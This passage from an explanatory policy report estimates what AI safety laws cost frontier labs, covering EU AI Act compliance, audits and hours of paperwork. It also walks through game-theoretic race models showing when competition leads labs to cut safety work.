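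CEPS and the Center also disagreed about how much a single company would pay. Mueller estimated that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thought the Center had reached this number by adding two CEPS estimates, €330,000 to set up a quality management system (a company's written procedures for checking its own work) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The €330,000 was the top of a range that began at €193,000, and a company that already had such a system would not pay to set it up again for each new product.

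CEPS was defending its own work, which it had done for the institution that proposed the law. Its objections are still convincing because they follow from what the 17% figure measured. That figure can't be used for general-purpose models, whose developers have different duties and far larger budgets.

### An estimate for general-purpose models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with Article 28b, a set of duties the European Parliament had proposed for general-purpose models, would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, chose this version because it was the strictest still under negotiation. The estimate does not cover the final law.

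The group started with the staff needed for additional testing inside the company. It assumed five extra people working for three months at San Francisco salaries, three of them paid €200,000 a year and two about €425,000. That comes to roughly €362,500 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. The group added a third to the testing time for each tenfold increase in computation. It then added an outside evaluation and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. Adding the parts gives these totals:

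| Training computation | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society had a stake in the result. It published the memo shortly before the last round of negotiations on the Act, called the costs "negligible" and recommended stricter binding rules than those then under discussion. It also described its calculations as back-of-the-envelope.

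Some of the group's choices raise the estimate. It charged the full €360,000 to every model, though most of that pays for a quality management system that a company sets up only once. It also allowed for a second outside evaluation in case the model failed the first. The quality management system accounts for €330,000, the same figure that the Center for Data Innovation appears to have used, so the two estimates partly rest on the same number.

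Other choices lower the percentage. The group counted the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware as investment in one model, although a lab can reuse them for later models. If only a quarter of the hardware cost were assigned to GPT-4, the investment would fall from €457 million to about €147 million, and compliance would cost 0.7% of it instead of 0.22%. The estimate also leaves out delay and most of the cost of fixing whatever the tests reveal, so it is closer to the cost of testing and paperwork than to the full cost of obeying the law.

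This cost would be small even if the estimate were far too low. A lab that released ten models a year, each at the top cost of €1.41 million, would pay about €14 million, or roughly 0.02% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its October rate. If the true cost were five times as high, it would still be less than 0.1% of that revenue, and less than the roughly $120 million in computation that even an efficient set of filters might cost the company.

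### One bill, three budgets

The Future Society's percentages fall so steeply because the investment in the largest model is 33 times that in the smallest, while the compliance cost is not even twice as large. Compliance is close to a fixed cost. An invented example with two possible bills shows the effect:

| Development budget | Share taken by a $1 million bill | Share taken by a $5 million bill |
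|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 50% |
| $100 million | 1% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The smaller compliance cost is close to The Future Society's estimate for GPT-4, and the larger one allows for that estimate being much too low. A percentage means little unless you know the budget it is taken from. The same $5 million may be trivial for one developer and ruinous for another, depending on their budgets.

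The thresholds currently keep most developers out of the top row. By The Future Society's figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the computation at which the EU's main duties begin, needed an investment of about €61 million. As computing gets cheaper, a developer with a modest budget could cross a fixed compute threshold. It would still avoid most of the compliance work in California and New York if its revenue stayed below $500 million, but the EU has no such revenue test for models with systemic risk.

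### Estimates in hours of work

Officials usually estimate the cost of a new rule by counting the hours staff will spend on it. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) of the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI) compared some of these estimates with chatbots' estimates. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply with three rules.

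A California privacy rule requires businesses to assess the risks of handling personal information. The official estimate was that compliance would take 120 hours in the first year, while estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580 hours. Rinehart concluded that official figures may be systematically too low.

The exercise is very weak evidence for that. The chatbots were playing the role of compliance officers and had no records of what companies had spent. They also disagreed with each other. ChatGPT's range for the same rule was 90 to 250 hours, which includes the official figure. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the chatbots' answers only as a gut check.

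A better reason to doubt official figures is a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, cited by Rinehart. It found that officials had underestimated the burden of one rule by as much as $270 million and overestimated that of another by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors ran in both directions, they don't show that the true cost is usually higher than the official estimate.

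The privacy rule is also a poor guide to frontier labs' costs, since it could apply to as many as 52,000 businesses. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is a closer match. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to report every quarter, much as SB 53 now does for internal risks. The bureau expected the rule to take 5,000 hours of work a year in total and to cover no more than 15 companies. That works out to about 333 hours per company if there were 15, or 1,000 if there were five.

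ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for this rule, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. At about $100 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers, Claude's estimate comes to around $115,000. Industry groups objected that 5,000 hours was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each firm. Even the highest of these figures is under $1 million, so the differences between them hardly matter for a frontier lab.

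All of these figures are forecasts. Records of actual spending would be better evidence, but a lab would struggle to tell which hours it spent because of the law, since the same staff write the same documents for customers, investors and regulators.

### The price of an outside audit

Audits could become one of the larger compliance costs. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to commission a full audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire one. An audit can help a company limit its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, so some may pay for one anyway.

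In 2023, The Future Society estimated that the price of an outside evaluation would start at about €101,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and rise to €410,000 at 10²⁶. The group based these figures on expert advice and testing costs in other regulated industries rather than on market prices, because academics and non-profits did most such evaluations at the time.

A full audit would cost more than an evaluation of one model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading labs, would give auditors more confidential information and make them rely less on the company's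 word. The top two are not yet feasible. The paper also recommends that monitoring continue between audits, which would make the cost recurring.

Suppose an audit of this kind takes ten specialists six months, and each earns €425,000 a year, the figure The Future Society used for its most expensive staff. Their pay would come to about €2.1 million. If the auditing firm charged twice that to cover its overheads and profit, the fee would be €4.3 million, about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

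Delaying a release for an audit could cost a lab far more than the audit's fee. If the lab had to wait for the auditors before releasing a model, a one-week delay might cost it about $160 million in gross margin, based on the earlier figures for a delay that no rival exploits. The lab would avoid most of this loss if the audit ran alongside its own testing or examined the company once a year.

Companies may have to wait for an audit because qualified auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues list training more of them without lowering quality among the most urgent problems. California's independence rules will narrow the choice further. An auditing firm cannot assign anyone who was responsible for the same work at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and the people who best understand a frontier lab's safety work have often done it recently.

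## How does a safety cost turn into competitive pressure?

A safety cost creates competitive pressure when a lab that avoids it can take business from a lab that doesn't. A frontier lab probably spends a few million dollars a year on complying with safety laws, which is too little to create much pressure, but a month's delay or a noticeable loss of performance could create substantial pressure. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how large a cost has to be before labs give up safety measures they would all prefer to keep.

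### A game with two labs

This example simplifies a model of races between AI developers from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira et al., 2019). Two labs split a market worth 4 units in proportion to their speeds. A safe lab has a speed of 1 and pays a safety cost, c. An unsafe lab has a speed of 1.5 and pays no safety cost, but it has a 55% chance of an accident that wipes out its earnings. Each lab chooses whether to be safe without knowing the other's choice, and wants to maximize its own average earnings.

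If both labs are safe, each gets half the market and earns 2 − c. If both are unsafe, each still gets half but keeps it only 45% of the time, so it earns 0.9 on average. If only one is unsafe, it gets 1.5/2.5 of the market, or 2.4 units, which is worth 1.08 after allowing for accidents. The safe lab gets the other 1.6 units and earns 1.6 − c. A lab's average earnings at three different costs are:

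| Lab's choice | Rival's choice | c = 1 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a safety cost of 1, a lab earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does. It earns 1.08 instead of 1.00 against a safe rival, and 0.90 instead of 0.60 against an unsafe one. In this prisoner's dilemma, both labs choose to be unsafe and earn 0.90 each, although they would earn 1.00 each if both were safe.

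At a cost of 0.8, a lab does best by matching the choice it expects from its rival. If it expects the rival to be safe, it earns more by being safe (1.20 versus 1.08), and if it expects the rival to be unsafe, it earns more by being unsafe (0.90 versus 0.80). The labs could therefore both end up safe or both end up unsafe. At a cost of 0.5, a lab does better by being safe whatever its rival does, so there is no dilemma.

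Against a safe rival, a lab does better by being safe if 2 − c is more than 1.08, so the cost c must be below 0.92. Against an unsafe rival, it does better by being safe if 1.6 − c is more than 0.9, so c must be below 0.7. The labs are better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when 2 − c is more than 0.9, so c must be below 1.1.

| Cost of safety | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | Both labs are safe, whatever they expect of each other |
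| 0.7 to 0.92 | Each lab is safe if it is confident enough that the other will be |
| 0.92 to 1.1 | Both labs are unsafe, though both would earn more if both were safe |
| Above 1.1 | Both labs are unsafe, and neither would gain from mutual safety |

When the cost of safety is between 0.7 and 0.92, a small increase means a lab must be much more confident that its rival will be safe before it should be safe itself. At a cost of 0.8, a lab should be safe if it thinks there is at least a 45% chance that its rival will be. At 0.9, it needs to be 91% sure. The cost can therefore undermine safety well before it is high enough to make a lab unsafe even when it trusts its rival to be safe.

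The cut-offs also show how much of the problem comes from competition. If being unsafe brought no extra speed, a lab would accept a safety cost of up to 1.1, its average loss from accidents. Extra speed lets an unsafe lab take 0.4 units of business from a safe one, which it keeps 45% of the time. That average gain of 0.18 lowers the cut-off from 1.1 to 0.92 when the rival is safe. When the rival is unsafe, a safe lab loses the whole 0.4, which lowers the cut-off to 0.7. In this game, the prospect of losing business to an unsafe rival lowers the cut-off more than twice as much as the prospect of taking business from a safe one.

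The example uses a very high risk, 55%, so that all of these outcomes are possible. At a 10% risk, an unsafe lab would earn 2.16 against a safe rival, more than the 2 it could earn by being safe even if safety cost no money. With these speeds, a lab facing a safe rival would refuse free safety work at any risk below one in six, because the work would still slow it down.

### Long races, short races and second chances

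In Han and colleagues' full model, labs earn money in each of many rounds, and the first to finish also wins a large prize, which stands for dominance in some area of AI. The labs, in a simulated population of 100, tend to copy whichever strategy earns more rather than calculate their best choice. The two-lab game above corresponds to a very long race in which nobody detects unsafe work and the final prize is too distant to matter.

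In a short race, the prize matters so much that the money cost of safety doesn't affect what labs choose. Suppose again that unsafe labs are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. When the risk of an accident is above 33%, the labs would earn more on average if all of them were safe, but safe behaviour takes over the population only when the risk is above 78%. (For a speed of s, the two limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).) At a risk between these limits, such as 55%, the labs end up unsafe even if safety costs nothing. A government that paid for all of their safety work would not change this unless it also made up for the lost time.

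Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety would reduce social welfare when the risk is below 33%, a range they call the "innovation zone". But they measure welfare by the labs' average earnings, which leave out the harm an accident might do to anyone else. Counting that harm would make safety worthwhile at lower risks.

In the two-lab game, suppose an accident at either lab wipes out both labs' earnings, and the labs' risks are independent. The cut-offs for individual choices stay at 0.92 and 0.7, because a rival's risk reduces a lab's earnings by the same proportion whatever the lab does. But two unsafe labs now both escape an accident only about 20% of the time, so they earn 0.4 each and would gain from mutual safety up to a cost of about 1.6, instead of 1.1. The range of costs that produces a prisoner's dilemma becomes nearly four times as wide, because each lab has more to gain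 from its rival's care but no more reason to take care itself.

Repetition can help labs cooperate. Suppose the labs play the original game many times at a cost of 1, an accident wipes out only one round's earnings, and each lab stays safe until the other cheats. A lab that cheats gains 0.08 in the first round and loses 0.10 in every later one. Cheating is a net loss if the chance of another round is above 44%. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, that threshold rises to 67%. Secrecy and the belief that the race is nearly over therefore both make cooperation harder.

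Han and colleagues tested a similar strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. It did well in long races but not in short ones, where an unsafe lab could win the prize before retaliation had much effect. Their formula overstates how well the strategy does, because it leaves out the risk of an accident when the lab copies an unsafe rival. The calculation above includes that risk, and cooperation is still the better choice.

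*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates races in which each developer may compete with only some of the others. Unsafe behaviour was much less common when a few developers had many competitors and most had few. When every developer had the same number of competitors, the results hardly differed from those of Han and colleagues. The leading frontier labs nearly all compete with one another, so the second, less hopeful result probably fits them better.

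### Cheaper computing power

Real labs can also choose how much safety to buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled labs that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Two equations give the results of that choice:

performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)ᵝ

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)ᵅ ÷ performanceᶿ

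A and B measure how productive a lab is at safety work and performance work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. "Safety" is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of not causing one.

The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the lab spends more on safety. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax. Some of the tax remains even when θ is 0, because a lab cannot use the same chips for safety and performance at once. θ can be negative if customers reject unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

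The labs then compete for a prize worth 1, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A lab with a performance of 3 against a rival's 1 wins 75% of the time. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, which cancels the prize and may cause every lab a further loss.

For identical labs, Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose that computing power becomes so cheap that every lab uses four times as much, divided in the same proportions as before. Its safety is then multiplied by 4 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5, the critical value of θ is 1. Starting from a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance changes as follows:

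| θ | Odds of safety | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rise from 9 to 12.7 | 93% |
| 1 | Stay at 9 | 90% |
| 2 | Fall from 9 to 4.5 | 82% |

When θ is low, cheap computing power lets labs buy more safety along with more performance. When θ is high, the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes, so raising the price of computing power would reduce the danger by slowing performance gains. A tax on chips could therefore make AI either safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, which is hard to measure. Jensen and colleagues had good evidence that performance improves steadily with computing power, but much less evidence about safety.

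### When helping one lab backfires

Cloud companies already give some AI developers cheap computing power, and a government could do the same for a lab it trusted. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single lab can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as one likes, provided that the labs would lose something besides the prize in a disaster. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk.

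The difference arises because extra performance improves a lab's chance of winning the contest less when the lab is already far ahead. If two labs have equal performance, one that raises its own by 10% increases its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. If it already has nine times its rival's performance, the same improvement increases its chance only from 90% to 90.8%. A lab that far ahead can therefore use its cheap computing power for safety.

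With a modest subsidy, the lab is still in a close race and spends much of the extra computing power on performance. Unless θ is low, this makes its system harder to keep safe. Its rival may also cut back on safety to keep up.

If one lab is better than the other at improving performance, which lab to help depends on θ. When θ is low, both labs are willing to invest in safety, but helping the stronger one puts more pressure on the weaker one to cut corners. So it is better to help the weaker lab, at least if either lab can cause a disaster. When θ is moderately high, it is better to help the stronger lab, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on it. In one example, where the stronger lab was twice as productive and the subsidy halved the price of computing power, giving no subsidy was safest at the highest values of θ.

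Whether a government should help the more careful lab depends on what makes that lab careful. Suppose one lab believes safety is hard to achieve, its rival believes it is easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Helping the lab that thinks safety is hard then reduces the risk if the labs' beliefs differ enough, but can increase it if they differ only slightly.

If the labs agree about how hard safety is, but one thinks a disaster would be worse than the other does, it is often better to help the *less* worried lab. That lab is quicker to cut safety when it falls behind, so a lead changes its behaviour more, while the worried lab stays fairly careful without help.

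These results are less certain than mathematical proofs. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the equations exactly, so they had a computer repeatedly find each lab's best response to the other until neither would gain by changing its strategy. They did this for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. They also assumed that a better AI system raises a lab's chance of winning but not the value of the prize. If a better system also made the prize more valuable, a heavily subsidised lab might keep improving its system and never turn to safety.

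### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They studied how the chance of disaster changes with the number of teams and what the teams know about each other. Each team has an ability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its ability minus its precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster equals the share of precautions that the winner skipped. A winner with precautions of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

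The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The next table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum ability of 2. A completely safe team loses one point, which is half the largest possible difference in ability between teams. The last two columns halve that loss, which has the same effect in the formulas as doubling the maximum ability.

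| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 2 teams, half the safety cost | 5 teams, half the safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, because each team has a smaller chance of winning if it stays safe. An exception is when teams know only their own ability, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum ability of 5, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

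Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that dividing an industry among more firms increases the danger. In their model, a fixed pool of resources shifts from safety towards speed as the number of firms grows. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to make them worse off.

Surprisingly, the table shows that knowing the teams' abilities increases the risk of disaster. When every team knows every other team's ability, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 takes precautions of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Teams that know nothing about ability can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race or only add danger to a race they would win anyway.

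This result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome. They wrote about states, but the reasoning also applies to labs. Their model has a "decisiveness" parameter that sets how reliably a lead produces a win. Suppose two equal rivals are both fully safe and one gives up a tenth of its precautions. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if decisiveness is 2, to 65% if it is 6 and to 88% if it is 20. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it would rise to 100%.

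Competitors who learn each other's abilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. In their main example, races in which competitors knew each other's abilities were more dangerous than races in which each knew only its own when decisiveness was above 6, and safer when it was below 6. More decisive races were also usually more dangerous in themselves, because giving up a little safety gained a competitor more.

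They illustrated this with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race, and the United States hurried its own satellite programme. In the missile race, American officials wrongly believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because missile counts do not show how much safety either side gave up.

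Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster, as a lab might while testing a model that never reaches the market. This lowers safety further, because each side bears the full cost of its own precautions while part of the benefit depends on its rival's. Suppose neither side knows its own ability, both sides' precautions count equally, and enmity is 0.9. Each side then takes only 55% of the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered, unless the race was already mild enough for both to be fully safe.

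### What if nobody wins outright?

Most of these race models have a single winner. Today's market looks different, since several labs sell similar AI systems and rivals can often catch up within a year. Labs may still behave as if there will be one winner if they expect the first system above some level of ability to dominate all later ones. Their beliefs about how the race ends could therefore affect their behavior more than their current market shares do.

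Competitive pressure remains even without a single winner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously and can speed up or slow down at any time. Each firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and if the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits.

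The results again divide into three ranges. If the risk from racing is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety research is. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed. Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. (This α and β are unrelated to those in Jensen and colleagues' model.)

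If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If a rival's progress did no harm, β would be 0 and the two limits would be equal, so neither firm's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do. Faster safety research lowers both limits, so raising g to 0.75 reduces them to 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the risk is 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. That is between the original limits, so the firms might race or hold back, but it is above both of the new limits, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

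Knowing about a rival's progress helps firms hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it weakens precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so they learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, and each can use the information to check whether the other is still holding back. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint can become impossible if rivals take long enough to find out.

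The second model is more realistic on this point because frontier labs update their plans constantly. But it still has only two firms, and both know how large the risk is. Trust also matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can stop only once and is unsure whether its rival is the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

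### What if the prize can grow, or safety costs no time?

The competitive part of the pressure comes from the fixed prize, which makes one lab's gain another's loss. Suppose instead that each lab in the two-lab game serves its own customers and earns 2 units multiplied by its speed. A safe lab earns 2 − c. An unsafe lab earns 3 units but keeps them only 45% of the time, so it averages 1.35, whatever its rival does. A lab would choose safety only if it cost at most 0.65, which is less than in the original game, but neither lab would gain from a change in the other's choice. At a cost of 1, both labs would still be unsafe, but they would be doing it to grow faster, and an agreement between them would not help.

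AI markets combine both situations. Demand is growing fast enough for several labs to expand at once, but they also compete for the same business customers. Models that assume a fixed prize probably exaggerate how much labs would gain from restraining each other. They also leave out the benefits customers lose when useful products arrive later.

All of these models assume that safety work slows a lab down or uses resources that could have improved performance. That assumption is reasonable for a long round of testing before release, but it fits poorly when safety training earns back its cost by making an AI system easier to sell.

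How much safety slows a lab down can matter more than how much money it costs. In the original two-lab game, suppose that safety still costs 1 but an unsafe lab is only 1.1 times as fast as a safe one, instead of 1.5. Against a safe rival, a lab now earns 0.94 if it is unsafe and 1.00 if it is safe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 0.90 if it is unsafe and 0.905 if it is safe. Both labs therefore choose safety, though only by a small margin in the second case, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears even though the money cost hasn't changed.

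Real labs may not respond to these incentives as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people's choices in a similar game, but the labs' own records are more direct evidence. If the models are right, labs are more likely to cut corners on safety work that takes weeks during a close race than on filters that add 1% to computing costs.

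## What changes when every lab must bear the cost?

When every lab must bear a safety cost, no lab falls behind because of it, so each can accept a much larger cost than it would alone. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of two labs expressed this view at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

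*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much difference a common rule could make in a hypothetical race between three identical labs. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has a growing supply of computing power. It uses a fixed share to make its models more capable, another 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. At full speed, the share for capability research is 50% and the race takes 18 months. A slower race gives safety researchers more time to learn before the models become dangerous.

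Any of the three labs can cause a catastrophe, such as losing control of its AI, that wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth 1 unit, and one also wins a commercial prize worth 3 units. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

### The price of one more month

Suppose that one of three evenly matched labs takes a month longer. It would receive its earnings a month later, which would cost it 0.25% of their value. Its chance of winning the prize would also fall from 33.3% to about 31.7%, a relative drop of 5%. The prize makes up half of what the lab expects to own at the end, so this drop would cost it another 2.5%. In total, the month would cost the lab 2.75% of its expected earnings.

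In return, the lab gets a better chance of avoiding a catastrophe that would leave it with nothing to own. Let V be the percentage increase in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe if all three labs take a month longer. If only one lab slows down, the gain is about a third of V, because the other two remain as dangerous as before. The lab accepts the delay only if a third of V is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

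Under a common rule, all three labs finish a month later, so none falls behind the others. Each lab loses only the 0.25% from waiting and gets all of V, so the delay is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25%. Gan also considers labs that choose separately but compete for a prize that doesn't depend on speed, as in a lottery. Each lab then loses 0.25% and gets a third of V, so V must be at least 0.75% for the delay to be worthwhile.

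| Situation | Smallest V that justifies another month | With three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | r | 0.25% |
| Separate choices, prize unaffected by speed | Nr | 0.75% |
| Race for the prize | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% |

Here r is the monthly cost of waiting (0.25%), N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (0.5), and κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning (0.075).

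To accept a month's delay, a racing lab thus needs 33 times as much safety in return as it would under a common rule. If a month's delay by all three labs would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 73.5%, V is about 6%. Labs would accept that delay under a common rule, but not while racing.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

As the labs slow down, each additional month adds less safety. They keep slowing until V has fallen to the smallest value they will accept, which gives these results:

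| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month rule is close to a pause. It ends only because the labs in the model double their computing power every six months, so even a tiny share of that power eventually becomes large. It is easier to imagine a government adopting the 12-month limit, but that limit reduces risk less than half as much.

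One lab acting alone achieves much less than either version of the rule. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under a common rule. Most of that drop comes from the restrained lab's own models, since the risk would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals hadn't slowed at all.

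The restrained lab also loses by its restraint. Applying Gan's formulas to four cases gives these average payoffs:

| What the labs do | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Payoff of the lab that acts alone | Payoff of each other lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 25% | – | 0.48 |
| One holds back, two race | 43% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| All three follow the common rule | 94% | – | 1.59 |
| Two follow the rule, one races at 50% | 61% | 2.24 | 0.54 |

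A lab that holds back alone reduces its own payoff by about a fifth and more than doubles each rival's. Its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty. If all three labs hold back, each lab's payoff is more than three times what it is in the race. But a lab can then raise its payoff by about 40% by returning to full speed, so a voluntary pledge would not hold in this model. The White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race either, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

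When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too or speed up, depending on how much the prize is worth. In Gan's model of three labs, a slight slowdown by one leads the others to slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business, and to speed up if it is worth less.

### When labs must spend more on safety

A government could also require every lab to do more safety research without limiting how fast the labs move. In a race, raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule on speed, the same increase leaves a risk of 4.1%.

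In the race, part of the gain is lost because the labs speed up. When safety researchers learn faster, an extra month removes less danger, so V falls below the 8.3% that a racing lab demands. The labs then raise capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, the maximum. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46% under the model's formulas. Racing faster therefore cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

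Diminishing returns explain more of the disappointing result. In the model, five times as much computing power lets safety researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast, and they still have less than 18 months to learn.

Real labs would probably not speed up this much. To spend 25% on safety and 75% on capability research, a lab has to stop serving customers. This would bankrupt a real company, but it has no financial effect in the model, which leaves out revenue earned during the race. The model is more convincing on the direction of the effect, which is familiar from other safety rules. People sometimes take more risks when they are better protected.

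### How much depends on the inputs

Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan repeats the calculation with a risk of 25%. A racing lab then accepts another month if V is at least 1.7%, which is about seven times the threshold under a common rule, compared with 33 times when the risk is 75%. Under the common rule, the race would last about 48 months and the risk would fall from 25% to 3.8%. The rule still makes a large difference, but there is less risk to remove.

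The 8.3% figure also reflects Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. Gan chose the strength of competition that would make them do so. A year's lead has to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 in the 75% case, but improve them by only about 12% in the 25% case. The same spending fits both fierce competition in a very dangerous race and mild competition in a less dangerous one, so the model can't measure how fierce competition between real labs is.

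In Gan's analysis, two separate problems drive the race. Labs compete for the prize, and each lab ignores the safety its own delay would give its rivals, an externality of the kind described earlier. Removing only the contest reduces the risk from 75% to 12%. If the contest remains but each lab counts the full danger its own speed creates, the risk falls to 33%. Averaging over the two orders of removing the problems, Gan attributes 65% of the excess risk to the contest. In the 25% case, the contest's share is only 44%.

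These results all depend on time making AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing from an extra month, delay would only prolong the period in which an accident could happen, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Gan's rule also serves the labs' joint interests rather than society's. It ignores what customers lose by waiting years for better products and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone other than the labs.

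### How many labs there are

The more rivals a lab has, the more it can gain by getting ahead of them. Gan's results for different numbers of labs are:

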